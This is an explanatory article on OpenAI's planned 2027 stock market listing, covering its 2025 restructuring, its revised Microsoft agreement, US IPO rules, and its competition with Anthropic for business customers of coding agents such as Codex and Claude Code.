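# OpenAI's planned 2027 stock market listing and its contest with Anthropic for business customers

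## What Brockman said, and how a US company goes public

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Its closest rival, Anthropic, makes the Claude models. Both sell AI to consumers and organisations, and both spent much of 2026 preparing an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on a stock exchange. Anthropic completed its IPO in November 2026. OpenAI remains private, and its leaders speak of a listing in 2027. The two compete hardest for business customers, who buy staff subscriptions, coding tools, and metered access to the models for use in their own software.

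On Wednesday 4 November 2026, at a Wall Street Journal technology conference in Napa, California, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was asked whether the company could be ready to go public in 2027. He replied, "I think so." The English wording comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers* (2026), a short article that draws on Reuters and adds that he gave no listing date. A Chinese article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), reports the same exchange, but it also relies on Reuters and so adds little independent confirmation.

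Brockman also said that business customers now supply most of OpenAI's revenue, though this depends partly on which sales the company counts as business. Business sales once made up only about 30% of the total, but they overtook consumer sales, which also kept growing. Brockman called the first two quarters of 2026 fairly difficult. In the third quarter, he said, annualized revenue rose 70%, mainly because the enterprise business doubled. He attributed this to investment built up over a long period, not to a few lucky weeks. The fullest account of the talk is 24matins' *OpenAI prépare déjà son avenir à Wall Street* (2026), which is in French.

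In the talk, Brockman admitted that until recently people had hardly discussed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes and changes software on instruction, while Anthropic gained ground with its own, Claude Code. Brockman now wants to combine Codex with ChatGPT in a single system that carries out tasks independently, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), a brief report for a Chinese business daily, links the third-quarter recovery to new products, including the model GPT-5.6 Sol and a product called ChatGPT Work.

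Brockman helped found OpenAI in 2015 and is its president. Kitson notes that he recently took on oversight of product development as well, so in Napa he was describing the sales of products he now runs. The chief executive (Sam Altman), the finance chief (Sarah Friar), the chief accounting officer and a majority of the directors must all sign the document that registers an IPO, but the title of president does not require Brockman to.

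The 70% figure refers to growth in annualized revenue, which is a recent period's sales scaled up to a year, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Suppose a company sells $1 billion in June, $1.2 billion in July, $1.4 billion in August and $1.7 billion in September. Its annualized revenue rises 70% over the quarter, from $12 billion to $20.4 billion, but its sales from July through September total $4.3 billion. A fast-growing company's annualized revenue can therefore be far higher than its sales in any year so far.

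### Being ready, deciding and listing

The question in Napa was about readiness. A company is ready for an IPO when its accounts, audits and disclosures can withstand examination by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The directors decide separately whether to list, based on market conditions and the company's need for money, and a company can be ready for months without deciding to do so. A listing also requires the SEC to clear the documents and investors to offer a price the company will accept.

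Headlines soon treated these as the same, and all the examples here left out Brockman's "I think". The headline on Kitson's article presented his opinion as OpenAI's expectation. The article's last lines also changed the question, so that in its version Brockman affirmed that OpenAI could "actually go public next year". The page title of Radar Digital's *OpenAI forecasts IPO in 2027 with corporate revenue on the rise* (2026) turned his reply into a forecast, although the heading on the page itself mentioned only readiness. In the Russian trade press, the heading of Sostav.ru's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году* (2026) means "OpenAI will be ready for an IPO in 2027", but the words in the article's web address mean that OpenAI "plans" one.

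Other statements are better evidence of what OpenAI intends, though they have changed considerably. In November 2025, Friar said at the Journal's Tech Live conference that an IPO was "not on the cards right now" and that the company was not preparing for one (SFist, 2025). On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC but had not chosen a time. In August, Friar told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026).

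Altman sounded less eager. Fortune noted in June that he had earlier described himself on a podcast as "0%" excited about running a public company. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that by September he was calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Friar had gone in nine months from saying OpenAI was not preparing at all to naming a year. Given that history, the remark from the stage in Napa is best read as one executive's view that week.

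### The steps of an offering

A company that wants to list hires investment banks as underwriters, which buy the shares on offer and resell them to investors. The company works with the banks and its lawyers to write a registration statement, which for most US companies is Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances and its risks to potential investors.

Most companies now begin with a confidential draft S-1, which SEC staff review before the public sees it. Congress opened this route to smaller companies in 2012, and the SEC extended it to companies of every size in 2017. The staff usually send their first written comments after about four weeks. They may ask how the company counts its revenue, or why it leaves out a risk that seems important. The company answers and revises the draft, often several times. The SEC judges whether the disclosure meets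 the rules, not whether the shares are a good investment. OpenAI entered this stage in June and had not filed publicly by early December.

The company must file the S-1 publicly, together with the earlier drafts, at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of presentations that executives give to investors. Anthropic (2026), for example, filed publicly on 26 October and named its exchange, Nasdaq, and its trading symbol, ANT, but had not yet settled the number of shares or a price range. It opened its roadshow 15 days later, on 10 November, and proposed an offering of 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic would receive the money from just over 801 million new shares, and existing shareholders would keep the money from the other 23.6 million, which they already owned.

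During the roadshow, investors tell the underwriting banks how many shares they would buy and at what price, and the company can raise or lower its proposed price range if demand is stronger or weaker than it assumed. After the roadshow, the company asks the SEC to declare the S-1 effective and agrees on a final price with the banks, which then allot the shares. Anthropic reached this point on 18 November. Trading began the next day, when Nasdaq matched the first buy and sell orders in an opening auction. The auction price can differ widely from the offering price, but the company gains nothing directly from a first-day jump because it has already sold its shares to the banks.

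The final price also sets the company's valuation, which is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. If a company with 1 billion shares sells 50 million new ones at $40, it raises $2 billion and is valued at $42 billion (1.05 billion shares times $40). The sale of less than 5% of the company therefore determines the valuation of all of it. Private funding rounds set valuations in the same way. Kitson reported from Reuters in November that one such round could value OpenAI at more than $1.4 trillion.

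Nearly every large offering also gives the underwriters an option to buy extra shares. Anthropic's underwriters were to have 30 days to buy up to 123.75 million more shares, or 15% of the original 825 million. Banks use this option to steady the price. They typically sell 115 shares for every 100 in the offering, and so owe investors 15 shares they do not yet have. If the market price falls below the offering price, they buy those 15 in the market, which helps support the price. If the price rises, buying in the market would cost them money, so they exercise the option and get the shares at the offering price instead.

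Anthropic's shares first traded 24 days after its public filing. OpenAI could therefore wait until late in 2027 to announce a date and still list before the end of the year, if it had already finished the slower confidential work.

### What executives may say beforehand

The Securities Act of 1933 limits what a company can say while it prepares an offering. The company may not offer shares to the general public until it publicly files a registration statement. After that, any written offer must be a prospectus that meets the law's requirements or another document that the SEC's rules allow. The company may complete sales only once the registration is effective, which is why Anthropic's announcement of 26 October ends with a warning that the shares "may not be sold, nor may offers to buy be accepted" before then.

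The act defines an "offer" to include any attempt to sell a security or to invite someone to buy it, and the SEC has long read this to cover publicity that raises interest in a company's shares ahead of a sale. An enthusiastic interview can count as an offer even if the speaker never mentions a price. Lawyers call the offence "gun-jumping". It can lead the SEC to delay an offering, and it can give buyers a right to demand their money back. Sometimes the remedy is milder. When Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO in 2004, Google put the text of the interview into its prospectus.

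A confidential draft does not count as a filing for this purpose. On 4 November OpenAI was therefore still in the strictest period, five months after it had sent its draft to the SEC. The rules leave some room even then:

- A company may go on releasing the kind of factual business information that it regularly gives to customers and suppliers, as long as this contains no forecasts and nothing about the offering.
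- It may publish a bare notice that it plans an offering, with the amount, the purpose and the expected timing, but without naming the underwriters.
- It may sound out large institutional investors in private.
- Remarks made more than 30 days before the public filing are generally safe if they do not refer to the offering.

Brockman's appearance does not clearly fall under any of these. The 30-day protection does not apply if a speaker discusses the offering, and a conference answer is not a formal notice. Still, in saying "I think so," Brockman gave no amount, price or date and did not invite anyone to buy shares. The growth figures he gave in the same talk are arguably closer to what the rules are meant to restrain, since a 70% rise in one quarter can make people want shares.

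The law gives an executive in Brockman's position good reason to be brief whether the company has a firm date, a loose intention or no plan at all, so his short answer is poor evidence for any of them. The law didn't require him to answer, and executives in this period often decline to. He publicly expressed mild confidence that OpenAI could be ready in time, which doesn't commit the company to anything.

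Brockman was blunter with his own staff. In a memo of 3 December, he wrote: "We're going to become a public company". Bloomberg saw the memo, and *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) summarised it. He was explaining that employees should put near-term revenue ahead of measures such as weekly users because outsiders would soon examine the company's figures more closely. The quoted sentence states an intention to go public, while his answer in Napa concerned only readiness, but neither gives a date.

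## 2015 to 2025: how two research organisations became companies with shares to sell

A company needs shares to hold an IPO, and at first OpenAI had none. Its founders set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, which has no owners, so nobody could buy a part of it or collect its profits. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said its aim was to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Donors including Altman, Brockman, Elon Musk and Amazon's cloud division committed a total of $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

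By March 2019 OpenAI had come to expect that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, more than it thought it could raise as a nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). It therefore created a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes with a limit on their returns, and called it a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected to set lower ones in later rounds.

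Such stakes would have been very hard to trade on a stock exchange, where shares must be interchangeable. Two OpenAI stakes that cost the same could have different caps, and a stake close to its cap had little left to gain however well the company did. The partnership form itself would not have prevented a listing, since some American pipeline companies are listed partnerships. OpenAI could in theory have sold the public identical units with a single cap, but few investors want a share that stops rising at a fixed point.

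Even the profit caps may not have been fixed. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* relays press reports from 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would raise a cap of 100 times the original investment to more than 200 times within four years. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the post appeared.

Investors also had little power. They signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI didn't have much of a business to sell in 2019 either, when it had about 100 staff and intended to work on new technology rather than commercial products. That changed after it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

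### The October 2025 reorganisation

In 2024 OpenAI set out to replace its capped-profit structure. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but two state attorneys general were in a position to object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in that state. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits pressure from both for OpenAI's decision to leave the nonprofit in control.

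OpenAI completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and it can issue ordinary shares and list them. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received shares in the business in place of its claim on profits above the caps.

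OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the holdings on completion as 26% for the Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for other investors and current and former employees. It values the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, which implies $500 billion for the whole company. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation first committed $25 billion to health research and protection against AI's risks. Most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so a listing would make the $25 billion easier to raise.

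The caps are gone, and OpenAI describes all its equity as one type of traditional stock that gains value in proportion. Voting rights are a different matter. The Foundation alone holds a special class, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It can also remove them at any time. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

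- change its mission or its governance guidelines
- sell itself or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for an existing class, Class B
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N shares

On these terms, people who bought shares in an IPO would own part of OpenAI but could not appoint its directors. Investors have accepted something similar at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. But Zuckerberg is a shareholder looking after his own fortune, while the Foundation's directors owe their duties to its mission and to the public it serves. OpenAI's terms last as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and only the Foundation's board can decide to give them up.

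### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the reorganisation, on conditions that largely overlap. The most unusual one for a future shareholder is that OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety or security. A committee of the Foundation's board can also halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. In principle, the committee could hold back a product that the company was counting on for revenue, and shareholders could not demand that the directors put profit first.

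California also required OpenAI Group to have a majority of independent directors, and audit, pay and nominations committees made up entirely of independent directors. US stock exchanges have much the same rules, although they exempt companies with a controlling shareholder from some of them. OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year.

Bonta's office must receive at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. An IPO is not on that list, but companies often rewrite their charters when they go public, and some charter changes would require notice. Jennings must also receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

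The practical value of the Foundation's control depends on whether its directors would ever use it against the company. At the time of the reorganisation, seven of its eight directors, including Altman, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. One of the seven was to leave the company's board within a year. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

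Weissman overstated the point, since the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023. But Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not enforce its decision. That might reassure investors, but it is less reassuring for anyone relying on the Foundation to restrain the company.

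California's agreement states that it does not affect any other litigation, which includes the lawsuit Musk had brought over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins.

### The agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI also needed to agree terms with Microsoft, which had backed it since 2019 and had become its main supplier of computing and a seller of its models. According to its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, the figure press reports usually give for its investment, and had paid $11.9 billion of that. By then its stake had fallen to about 25%, partly because OpenAI had raised money from other investors.

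Microsoft (2025) published a new agreement on the day of the reorganisation, and Microsoft (2026) announced an amended one on 27 April 2026. The terms that matter most for a listing changed as follows:

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft | Lasts until experts verify AGI | Lasts through 2030, at the same percentage, with a cap on the total |
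| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products | Run through 2032; exclusive until AGI | Run through 2032; not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, though normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's computing | OpenAI buys a further $250 billion of Azure services; Microsoft loses its right of first refusal on new computing contracts | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |

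AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work. Under the 2025 agreement, if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, a panel of independent experts would check the claim. This would have been awkward in a prospectus, because OpenAI would have had to tell investors that some of its most important contract terms would change on an unpredictable date, after an event that experts define differently. The 2026 amendment put a fixed end date on the revenue share and removed the exclusive rights that had depended on AGI.

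The amendment also limited what OpenAI would owe, but the companies did not publish the amounts. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC source who put OpenAI's payments at 20% of revenue. Outlook Business' *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* attributes the figure to The Information, which relied on one unnamed person. If both figures are right, and the rate applies to all of OpenAI's sales, the payments would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. OpenAI would then owe nothing on further sales under this clause, even before 2030.

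In return for giving up its exclusive right to sell the models, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of the revenue when it resells OpenAI's products on its own cloud, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) explained. OpenAI can now supply business customers through Amazon and other clouds where many of them already kept their data. Fortune (2025) had credited the October agreement with ending Microsoft's exclusive cloud rights, but those for the API lasted until the April amendment.

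Microsoft and OpenAI remain closely tied. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, and at the end of that year OpenAI owed it $6.0 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought in $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox. At the end of October 2026, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (24matins, 2026) still listed the extra $250 billion of Azure purchases among OpenAI's plans. US rules require a prospectus to disclose large dealings with any shareholder that owns more than 5%, so OpenAI would have to set out these payments itself. Until then, Microsoft's accounts are one of the few audited sources on OpenAI's finances.

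Microsoft's annual report also indicates that if OpenAI were wound up, Microsoft's claim on the assets would not simply match its percentage of the company. This qualifies OpenAI's description of its equity as a single type of stock. Large investors in private companies often have special rights in a liquidation, which they usually exchange for ordinary shares at an IPO.

### Anthropic's shorter path

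Anthropic needed much less restructuring. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. They included Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and his sister Daniela, its president. It had ordinary shares without profit caps and no parent charity whose assets a state attorney general would need to protect. Its best-known backers, Amazon and Google, also supply it with computing and offer Claude to their cloud customers. Anthropic did adopt an unusual way of choosing its directors, which its 2026 prospectus describes.

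By December 2025, investors had valued Anthropic at $183 billion, a little over a third of OpenAI's valuation (Garfinkle, 2025).

### The first reports of IPO plans

OpenAI's leaders began to talk about a listing as soon as the reorganisation was complete on 28 October 2025. Altman said in a livestream that day that an IPO was "the most likely path for us, given the capital needs that we'll have". That week Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025) cited three people familiar with the plans, who said the company was considering a filing as early as the second half of 2026 and had discussed raising at least $60 billion. A valuation of $1 trillion would have been double the one OpenAI had just received. The same people expected annualized revenue of about $20 billion by the end of the year, with growing losses, and warned that the talks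 were early and the figures could change.

Reuters' sources also said that Friar, the finance chief, had told associates the company was aiming for a 2027 listing, while some advisers expected one in late 2026. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that an IPO was "not our focus" and that the company could not have set a date. A week later, Friar said an IPO was not on the cards. According to NDTV's *IPO Not On The Cards*, she explained that the company was still adjusting to its size and that she didn't want to "get wrapped around an IPO axle". If Reuters' sources were right, Friar already had 2027 in mind when she said this, and the main change by August 2026 was that she was willing to tell the staff.

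The first reports of a possible Anthropic IPO followed on 2 December 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that the company had hired the law firm Wilson Sonsini to prepare one, possibly as early as 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic plans an IPO as early as 2026, FT reports* (2025) relayed the story and said that Anthropic was negotiating a private funding round that could value it at more than $300 billion. It also quoted an Anthropic spokesperson, who said that companies of Anthropic's size commonly operate as if already public, but "We haven't made any decisions about when or even whether to go public".

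## 2025 to mid-2026: how the two companies came to compete for the same business customers

At the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic sold similar technology to largely different buyers. Friar told Bloomberg (2024) in October 2024 that consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT, which started at $20 a month, supplied roughly 75% of OpenAI's business. Anthropic earned most of its money through its API, which lets customers' own software call its models. Those customers were mainly companies and developers, who paid for the amount of text the models processed.

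SaaStr's *Anthropic may never catch OpenAI but it's already 40% as big* cites an estimate by the outside analyst Tanay Jaipuria that OpenAI got 73% of its revenue from consumer subscriptions and 27% from its API, while Anthropic got 15% and 85%. Anthropic's prospectus later showed a similar split. 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese article on the prospectus, gives $3.80 billion of metered revenue for 2025 (83%) and $0.79 billion from subscriptions (17%). The subscriptions include business plans, so individual subscribers supplied less than 17% of revenue.

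In August 2025 Friar said OpenAI had 5 million enterprise seats, according to an interview summary in TBPN Digest's *Sarah Friar* (2025). At $20 per seat per month, a price assumed here for illustration, those seats would have brought in $1.2 billion a year. *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* (Willison, 2026) cites a VentureBeat report from the same month, whose sources said Anthropic was earning the same amount, on an annualized basis, from two customers, the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Relying on two customers for about 30% of its revenue was a risk for Anthropic, but the revenue also showed how much programmers would pay for coding tools.

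### How business AI is sold

The simplest product is the seat, a subscription for one member of staff at a fixed monthly price. Large customers expect a single company login, compliance with health-privacy law and similar features before they buy thousands of seats. Seats give the seller steady income, but that income does not rise when employees use the product more.

API customers pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The seller charges separately for the text the model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). If a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token question with a 500-token answer costs 0.6 cents.

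A coding agent costs much more to run because it works in many steps and rereads its material at each one. Suppose it takes 40 steps to fix a bug, and at each step it reads 50,000 tokens of code and earlier results and writes 500. In total, it reads 2 million tokens for $4 and writes 20,000 for 20 cents, so the fix costs $4.20, 700 times as much as the question. Sellers usually discount text that the model has only just read, which lowers the actual cost considerably, but the fix still costs far more than the question.

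Customers can also buy the models through a cloud provider. A bank that already rents computing from Amazon can add Claude to the same bill, under a contract its lawyers have approved. Cloud marketplaces supplied about 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's reading of the prospectus. Anthropic counts the customer's full payment on these sales as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some cloud sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

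Both companies have moved business customers from fixed prices towards metered ones. In August 2025 Anthropic advertised its Enterprise seats as including enough usage for a typical working day. It later replaced this with a charge of $20 per seat plus all usage at API prices. An Anthropic spokesperson told The Information that the change came in November 2025. Many customers learned of it only when they renewed their contracts. OpenAI moved Codex from a price per message to a price per token on 2 April 2026 for most plans, and on 23 April for existing Enterprise customers.

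The models also became more expensive that month. Willison found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had twice the API price of GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost around 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6 once he accounted for its new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

### What one heavy user is worth

Willison, a software developer, measured his use of both coding agents over 30 days in spring 2026. At API prices, he would have owed $1,199.79 for Claude Code and $980.37 for Codex. He paid each company only $100 a month because he was on fixed-price individual plans, and a business would not have had that discount.

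The comparison with an ordinary chat user is then easy to work out:

| User | Monthly fee | Metered use | Revenue for the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat subscriber on the $20 ChatGPT plan | $20 | none | $20 |
| Programmer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan who uses Claude Code as much as Willison | $20 | $1,199.79 | $1,219.79 |

The programmer brings in as much revenue as 61 chat subscribers. But the seller spends far more on computing for the programmer, so the difference in profit is smaller than the difference in revenue.

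Willison calls himself a moderately heavy user, but Anthropic's data suggest that his bill is near the top of the range. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Enterprise customers' staff who did not use Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month each. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, or less than about $1,500. Most programmers' use of Claude therefore costs their employers less than the example implies.

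Even so, the bills surprised some customers. Uber's technology chief said the company had used up its full-year AI budget a few months into 2026, mostly on Claude Code. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), an unnamed AI consultant said an unnamed client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. In the same article, Matt Rogers, who runs the kitchen-appliance company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

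Willison reads the complaints as a good sign for the sellers, because he thinks a well-priced product is one that customers find uncomfortably expensive but still buy. Uber set its budget in 2025, before the agents became really useful, so it could hardly have foreseen the demand. That timing explains the overrun but doesn't show whether the money was well spent. Uber's operating chief, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the volume of AI-written code with more useful features for customers, and that without such a link the expense "becomes harder to justify".

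A model with a high price per token can still cost less per finished job. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, argued in Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 could cost less than rival models because it was right more often. The customer then pays for fewer repeat attempts and less human checking. His argument depends on his own cost model and holds only for tasks that cheaper models often get wrong.

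Metered customers can also leave quickly, and a programmer can often switch agents in an afternoon. Citing the prospectus, Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment.

### Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and opened it to the public in May. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. Claude Code then reads the project's files, edits them, runs commands and tests, and presents the changes for review, according to the research firm Sacra. It works in the terminal (the text window where programmers type commands), in code editors and in the cloud.

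OpenAI followed closely with Codex, which does much the same work as Claude Code. It released a terminal version in April 2025 and a cloud version in May that can handle several tasks at once on separate copies of a project. OpenAI had already used the name in 2021 for a model that completed lines of code and powered the first version of GitHub Copilot.

According to Willison, the agents became reliable enough for everyday work only in November 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5. On 12 February 2026, Anthropic said Claude Code's annualized revenue had more than doubled since the start of the year, to over $2.5 billion. More than half came from businesses, and the number of business subscriptions had quadrupled over the same period. Anthropic also cited an estimate that Claude Code was writing 4% of all public code changes on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

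Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates that Codex was at $1 billion in January 2026 and Cursor at $2 billion. Its figure for Claude Code matches Anthropic's announcement, so it is probably not an independent check. Evidence on the number of Codex users is thinner. An online discussion, *Anthropic Whales Dominate Usage Ahead of IPO*, attributes a figure of 5 million weekly users for June 2026 to OpenAI. Weekly users are also a poor guide to revenue, because one user may spend a hundred times as much as another.

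By then Claude Code let Anthropic sell directly to programmers it had previously reached through Cursor and Copilot. Anthropic could keep the whole price of the tool, but it was competing with two of its largest customers. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes named Claude Code as the biggest cause of the company's growth.

### Why coding came first

Programming suits an AI agent because a computer can check much of the result. If the agent's change breaks something, a test fails, and the agent can read the error and try again before a person looks at the work. The customer can also see fairly soon whether the program runs, whereas a mistake in a contract summary may stay hidden until there is a dispute.

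Many employers were also already paying for coding tools such as Copilot or Cursor. Programmers are expensive, so a tool that saves a few hours a month can pay for itself. Programmers also use coding agents for long stretches. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, which is more time than most people spend chatting with an assistant.

Developers then helped to sell the product. Anthropic told investors that developers often tried Claude on their own and pressed their employers to adopt it, and that colleagues trusted their judgement of technical tools. This let the company grow with a smaller sales force than most large suppliers of business software. It is also why Anthropic records the computing used by free users as a sales and marketing expense.

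It is less certain whether other office workers will follow. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, cites an old saying among venture investors that a company's first customers are often unlike the rest of the market. When software becomes cheaper to write, companies may write more of it, but an insurer that processes claims faster does not receive more claims, so it may need less work done. The low spending of staff who do not use Claude Code fits this concern, although it may also reflect how new the other products are.

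Anthropic's main attempt to reach those workers is Claude Cowork, which reads files, opens applications and carries out office tasks without showing the user any code. Anthropic released a preview in January 2026. According to the prospectus, customers adopted Cowork faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. Cowork had an easier start, though, because Anthropic had far more customers by 2026.

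### OpenAI's turn to business

At the start of 2026, most ChatGPT users did not pay for it. In February, OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, of whom 50 million were consumer subscribers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Hits Core Targets Despite Stretch Goals*, The Information reported that OpenAI expected a large shift in its subscription revenue and was counting on a cheaper plan with advertisements. OpenAI still projected total revenue of $30 billion for 2026, more than double that of 2025.

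In spring 2026, Friar responded to reports that OpenAI was missing internal targets. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Sees ‘Vertical Wall of Demand’ for Products* (2026), she said the company was beating its plan "at the highest level" but would not claim that it had met every goal. By April, more businesses in data from Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards, were paying Anthropic than OpenAI.

OpenAI responded by concentrating on fewer products. In March it announced that it would close Sora, a consumer video-making app that needed a lot of computing. It put more effort into Codex and began to combine it with ChatGPT, so that people who asked ChatGPT questions could also give it whole tasks. Anthropic made a similar move in September, when it began to merge Cowork with its own chat application. Kitson mentions that Brockman also took on responsibility for product development, which put one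 executive in charge of joining OpenAI's consumer and business products.

The company also hired people to sell and install them. When Willison analysed OpenAI's job advertisements in May 2026, he classed 229 of 703 openings, or 33%, as enterprise sales and support, compared with 105 of 390, or 27%, at Anthropic. Some of OpenAI's openings were for "forward deployed engineers", who work alongside a customer's staff and connect the models to its data and software. An agent that changes records or sends payments needs much more of this work than a chatbot does, because someone has to set its access rights, test it and respond when it fails. Willison's count depends on how he sorted the job titles and covers openings rather than hires, but it does show where OpenAI meant to grow.

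In February, Anthropic was still advertising Claude as the only leading model available on all three of the largest clouds. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models in April, and OpenAI could then offer them through Amazon's and Google's clouds, where Anthropic had been selling for years.

For several months, competition for programmers depended partly on which company had enough computing capacity to serve them. Sacra's Asplund writes in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle* that demand for Opus 4.6 was so heavy that Anthropic tightened its usage limits and its service deteriorated, and developers began to return to OpenAI for GPT-5.5. He thought OpenAI was better placed to take them on because it had more computing capacity on the way. In May Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, and said the deal would let it raise the limits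 on Claude Code.

By mid-August, Axios reported, OpenAI was on track to earn over half its revenue from enterprise customers by the end of the year.

### When Anthropic passed OpenAI

Jaipuria estimates that OpenAI's revenue was about 15 times Anthropic's at the start of 2024 and about five times at the end. Anthropic published later revenue figures at intervals, which Willison (2026) collected, and Stocktwits' *Anthropic Closing In On OpenAI* adds a figure for the first half of 2025. OpenAI's later figures became public mostly through press reports. Muppidi reported one for The Information in *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap*, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* relayed another report from the same outlet that compared the two companies.

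| Date | OpenAI, annualized | Anthropic, annualized | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | | $1 billion | SaaStr |
| About May 2025 | | $3 billion | Stocktwits |
| June 2025 | About $10 billion | $4 billion | SaaStr, which put Anthropic at 40% of OpenAI's size |
| End of 2025 | $20 billion | About $9 billion | Sacra's estimate for OpenAI; Anthropic for itself |
| February 2026 | $25 billion | $14 billion | Sacra's estimate for OpenAI; Anthropic for itself |
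| Between mid-February and early April 2026 | About $25 billion | $19 billion | The Information, through The Decoder |
| 6 April 2026 | | Over $30 billion | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | | Over $47 billion | Anthropic |
| End of July 2026 | | Over $65 billion | Bloomberg, through Axios |
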